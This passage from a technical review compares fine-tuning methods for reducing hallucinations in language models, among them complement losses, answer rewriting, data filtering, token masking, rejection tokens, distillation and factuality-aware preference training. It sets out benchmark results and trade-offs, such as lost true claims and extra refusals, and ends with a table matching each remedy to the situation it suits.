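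- **Long-form accuracy**, such as the share of true claims in generated biographies. The number of true claims matters too, since a model can raise the share by writing less.
- **Calibration error and mean confidence**, using the probability of the tokens that state the answer.
- **AUROC and accuracy at fixed coverage**, for example on the most confident 50% and 80% of answers.
- **Greedy and sampled decoding** for every accuracy score, with about ten samples per question.

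The table shows how to interpret the main patterns. Each one counts only if it is larger than the variation between seeds.

| Pattern compared with plain SFT | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy rises on facts the base model knew | The loss protected stored knowledge |
| Greedy accuracy rises only on facts the base model answered some of the time | Side effects moved some right answers into first place |
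| Accuracy changes only with sampling | The loss changed how often the model writes its second choice |
| Accuracy and AUROC stay the same, and ECE falls no further than with temperature scaling | The model is only less confident, and temperature scaling is the cheaper way to achieve that |
| Accuracy stays the same, but AUROC and accuracy at fixed coverage beat temperature scaling | The model is better at recognizing its doubtful answers |
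| ECE falls and AUROC falls | The loss lowered confidence in too many right answers, so the risk labels need checking |
| ECE rises and mean confidence is below accuracy | The penalty is too strong, or the model was not overconfident to begin with |
| The share of true claims in long answers rises, but their number falls | The model has become more cautious or brief, not more knowledgeable |

If leaving out the doubtful spans produces the same pattern as the complement loss, the penalty itself has added nothing.

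## Other remedies and when to prefer them

A complement loss leaves a doubtful claim in the training answer and limits how confident the model becomes in it. A developer with the same training set could instead delete the claim, drop the whole example, skip the risky tokens or change the target probabilities. Most of these remedies are better supported by evidence than PRISM, although several reduce errors largely by making the model write less or decline to answer.

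### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

*Stick to What You Know*, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, has the most thorough comparison. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into single claims. For each claim that requires knowledge, a helper model (GPT-5 mini) writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice without seeing the training answer. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The helper then deletes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains.

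The method was applied to 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. It deleted 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Running the helper model cost $44. At the same price per answer, processing the PRISM data would cost about $3,400, plus the computing time for the base model to answer ten times per claim.

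The trained models then described 500 entities from WildHalu, a test in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page, and wrote biographies of 500 people who do have one. An automatic checker compared each claim with retrieved evidence. The comparison included three other ways of preparing the answers:

- FLAME replaces the answers to factual prompts with the base model's own.
- Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's answers but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.
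- Uncertainty-based filtering, in a version called UNIT-cut, deletes claims from the original answers when the model gives them low probability.

| Training answers | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Number of supported biography claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers (standard SFT) | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
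| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

By these figures, Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported biography claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. It refused to write half of the biographies, mostly those of people about whom the standard model made things up. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and lost almost none of the supported ones, so it is the better choice for a system that has to answer.

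Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies depends on the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, 43.9% of claims were supported, slightly below UNIT-cut's share. But refusals are not enough by themselves, because a model seems to learn when to refuse only if the ordinary answers it trains on stay within its knowledge. In another experiment, every model trained on 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and only the share of known claims in the answers varied. The model trained on known claims alone refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. The model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported.

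The Recall Rewrite model also refuses questions it should answer. On one test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about things that don't exist, the published precision and recall imply that it refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for standard SFT. It refused 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which explains its 3.2-point drop on that test.

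Recall Rewrite checks whether a claim matches the base model's consistent answers, not whether it is true. It deleted a correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe because the base model always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. For the same reason, it would keep a false claim that the base model repeats consistently.

### Sources or the model's own knowledge

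*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the effects of truth and familiarity more directly. The study fine-tuned three chat models with about 7 billion parameters on either Wikipedia text or text that each model had written itself. One filter kept claims from the models' own text that Wikipedia supported. Another selected claims from that text using a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Every training set had the same number of claims per example, so shorter answers could not explain the differences. The table shows the share of supported claims in new biographies.

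| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own, claims picked at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own, approved by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

A model's own text was not reliably better than Wikipedia until a filter removed the errors. On medical terms, Mistral did 16 points worse with a random selection of its own claims than with Wikipedia text. This agrees with FLAME's poor results in the comparison by Becker and colleagues.

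The probe did better than the Wikipedia check by up to 8 points, although the text it approved contained more errors. The probe still needs some outside evidence, since it was trained on labels from a Wikipedia check on 151 to 250 other entities per subject. Every version of the training made answers much shorter. Mistral's biographies fell from 63 claims to about 10, and with the probe, Mistral declined 29% of requests.

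The most relevant result for a complement loss is that removing the claims the probe rejected from the Wikipedia text raised Mistral's score from 54.9% to 66.9%, even though nearly all the claims in that text were true. A complement loss with evidence-based risk scores, like those Xu and colleagues describe, would not have penalized the rejected claims.

### Dropping examples

NOVA (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*) filters whole examples, so it needs no claim extraction. The base model answers each instruction several times. An example gets a high familiarity score if these answers have similar internal representations and many of them agree in meaning with the training answer. A separate model rates each example's quality, and training uses only the examples that rank best on familiarity and quality combined.

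Keeping the top 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples raised the share of supported claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%. The number of facts per biography stayed about the same, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, rose from 51.9 to 60.5. However, three selection methods that ignore familiarity also reached about 48% with 5% of the data. Most of the gain on Alpaca therefore came from training on a small, well-chosen subset, and familiarity added about two points.

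Familiarity alone is a poor criterion for selecting training data. On a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, selecting without the quality score gave the best factual result, 55.6%, but lowered MT-Bench from 64.3 to 48.6. The full method scored 50.5% on the factual test and 64.6 on MT-Bench. Si and colleagues also measured confidence, which most of these studies don't. In the 15 worst answers from each model, the NOVA model assigned its own text lower probability than the standard model did. That is the desired direction, but 15 answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

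### Skipping tokens

Masking keeps the training text but excludes selected tokens from the SFT loss. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) choose the tokens without annotation. They run an instruction-tuned model over the training answers once and mask every token with a perplexity above 2.5. For a single token, perplexity is normally one divided by its probability, so this masks tokens with a probability below 0.4, which make up 20% to 24% of the total.

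Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on programming problems reduced its scores on other tasks by an average of 35%. Skipping the unlikely tokens reduced that drop to 0.2%. The programming score fell by 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose by 3.2% with skipping. Scoring the tokens took less than five minutes of GPU time. The experiments covered programming, mathematics and science questions, so they show that the method prevents forgetting but not that it reduces false statements.

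Token skipping and PRISM's complement loss act on opposite ends of the probability scale. If the model gives "Graz" a probability of 5% as Ilse Varga's birthplace, token skipping prevents it from learning the claim, while PRISM's gates don't apply the complement loss, so SFT still teaches it. At 96%, token skipping leaves the token in the SFT loss, and only a complement loss can lower its probability. Skipping also removes true facts that are new to the model and unusual wording that has nothing to do with facts. A developer who already has marked spans could restrict skipping to them.

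Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tested masking on text they knew to be false. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model to answer a question, check itself with a related question, answer again, and then commit to the answer or decline. The training examples need some wrong first answers, which ordinary SFT would teach as facts. Masking only those wrong answers raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly in all six models, by 1.2 to 5.1 points, but wrong answers also became more common in four of them. In Gemma 2 2B, right answers rose from 49.3% to 54.4% and wrong ones from 13.2% to 17.5%. Part of the effect of masking false text was to make the models more willing to answer, which would look like an improvement in knowledge if only right answers were counted.

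### A rejection token

A complement loss moves probability from the label to rival answers, which may also be false. SEAL moves it to a special token that states no fact. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add this rejection token to the vocabulary and split the training target between it and the label:

target for the rejection token: α = τ × (1 − p/m)

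target for the label token: 1 − α

p is the label's probability, m is the highest probability the model gives any token, and τ is 0.5. When the label is the top choice, the loss adds a further term, −log(1 − probability of the rejection token), so that the model doesn't reject answers it would get right.

Suppose the model gives Vienna 60% and Graz, the label, 5%. Then α is 0.5 × (1 − 0.05/0.60), or 0.46. The target assigns 0.54 to Graz, 0.46 to rejection and 0 to Vienna. The upward push on Graz is about half as strong as in ordinary SFT, and the model also learns to signal doubt in this context. SEAL needs no risk labels because it treats disagreement between the model and the label as the sign of a problem.

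SEAL's equations also imply that it slows the learning of an unfamiliar claim without capping the model's confidence in it, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. With τ at 0.5, the label's target never falls below 0.5. If training continues long enough for the label to become the top choice, α drops to zero and the target becomes 1, as in ordinary SFT. SEAL also does nothing about a false label that the model already prefers.

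At inference, the model never writes the rejection token. A beam search with eight candidates uses the token's probability to penalize uncertain continuations. The table shows closed-book results for Llama 3 8B trained on questions and answers generated from Wikipedia. The model was trained on short answers for TriviaQA and PopQA and, in separate runs, on long answers for the biographies.

| Method | TriviaQA | PopQA | Biography claims supported |
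|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.03% | 33.17% | 33.05% |
| SFT | 64.09% | 32.30% | 24.95% |
| SFT on familiar examples only | 65.40% | 35.83% | 28.24% |
| SEAL, greedy decoding | 65.61% | 36.34% | 27.40% |
| SEAL, penalized beam search | 66.52% | 38.95% | 29.75% |

With greedy decoding, SEAL did about as well as filtering. Its lead was clearer with beam search, but the baselines didn't use beam search, so the search itself may explain some of that lead. On the larger Mistral Nemo 12B, SEAL training with greedy decoding scored slightly below SFT on TriviaQA. PRISM's comparison with SEAL left out beam search, so it tested the weaker version.

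The rejection token seems to carry useful information, and a complement loss provides no such signal. In a test with 500 PopQA questions, the token's probability was below 10% for three quarters of the questions the model knew the answers to, and it was among the top three predictions for 78% of those it didn't. A developer can also let the model write the token and then replace the answer with a refusal.

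### Softer targets from a teacher

Distillation gives the freed probability to alternatives that are plausible under another model. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) add a term to the SFT loss that pulls the student's probabilities towards those of a larger teacher. They fine-tuned models on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and then had them summarize news articles.

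On one-sentence summaries, distillation raised factual consistency, as scored by Vectara's hallucination model, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B with a 70B teacher, and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B with a 32B teacher. On longer summaries, the gains were 0.2 or 0.3 points, and a different detector scored Llama lower after distillation, at 78.0% instead of 80.7%. The benefit is small and uncertain, because these results come from the strongest distillation setting tried on each model and vary by one or two points with the learning rate and batch size.

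Each training run took about an hour on four H100 GPUs, and the method needs no labels for claims. But the teacher must be available during training and must first be fine-tuned on the data, which could teach it the same false claims. Nguyen and colleagues tested only faithfulness to a supplied article, so their results don't show whether a teacher corrects errors in facts recalled from memory. TARGET-SFT also uses a teacher, and its results don't show this either.

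### Preference training after SFT

A developer can also leave SFT unchanged and correct its effects afterward. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces F-DPO, a version of DPO that labels each answer in a pair as factual or hallucinated. F-DPO swaps the two answers if the preferred one is hallucinated and the other is factual. It also requires a wider margin between them when only one is factual.

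With 45,000 pairs, F-DPO cut the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with noticeable factual errors from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO cut it to 30.2%. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o mini both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. On TruthfulQA, which has prepared answers, Qwen 2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%. Preference training can also damage other skills. In the NOVA experiments on Alpaca, a DPO version of FLAME made biographies more accurate than SFT alone but lowered the MT-Bench score from 51.9 to 46.7.

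### Choosing a remedy

If evidence shows that a claim in the training data is false, correcting or deleting it is better than penalizing it. A complement loss already requires extracting and checking the claims, which are the expensive steps. In Recall Rewrite, rewriting the answers cost only $3.44 of the $44 total. Deleting a claim keeps the model from training on it at all, whereas a complement loss only caps its probability.

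If the claims are true but unfamiliar, the choice depends on whether the model has to learn them. If it does, Kaplan and colleagues offer self-distillation to limit the forgetting, while Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining more suitable than SFT for adding knowledge. If it doesn't, the unfamiliar claims can be deleted. Closed-book tests directly support deletion, whereas PRISM has no such support.

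A complement loss is reasonable in a narrower case, where a claim is probably right but the evidence is mixed. Suppose most sources give Varga's birthplace as Graz and a few give Linz. Deleting the sentence would lose useful information, and SFT would push the model towards certainty. Adding "probably" to the answer would show readers the doubt, so a complement loss is worth trying mainly when the wording has to stay fixed and another part of the system uses the model's probabilities, for example to decide when to look something up.

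A complement loss may also help when the base model already holds a false belief, since deleting the claim from the fine-tuning data wouldn't remove that belief. If the developer knows the right answer, training on it is better. Otherwise, a complement loss can still weaken the belief, though it can't supply a replacement.

| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows that some training claims are false | Correct or delete them | Requires a reliable checker |
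| Claims are true but unfamiliar, the model need not learn them, and refusals are acceptable | Recall Rewrite | Many needless refusals and fewer true claims |
| The same, but the model has to answer | UNIT-cut, or NOVA for whole examples | Smaller gains in accuracy |
| The model must learn the new facts | Self-distillation during SFT, or retrieval | Some forgetting remains, or each query needs a search |
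| SFT only needs to teach a task or format | Freeze some parameters, or skip low-probability tokens | The model learns few new facts |
| No evidence, teacher or helper model is available | SEAL | Best results need a slower beam search |
| A stronger teacher is available that did not write the answers | Distillation | Small gains, shown only on summaries |
| SFT is finished and answer pairs with factuality labels exist | F-DPO | Can weaken other skills, and made one small model worse |
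| Support is mixed, the wording must stay, and the system uses token probabilities | Complement loss, with temperature scaling as a control | No published evidence on calibration |
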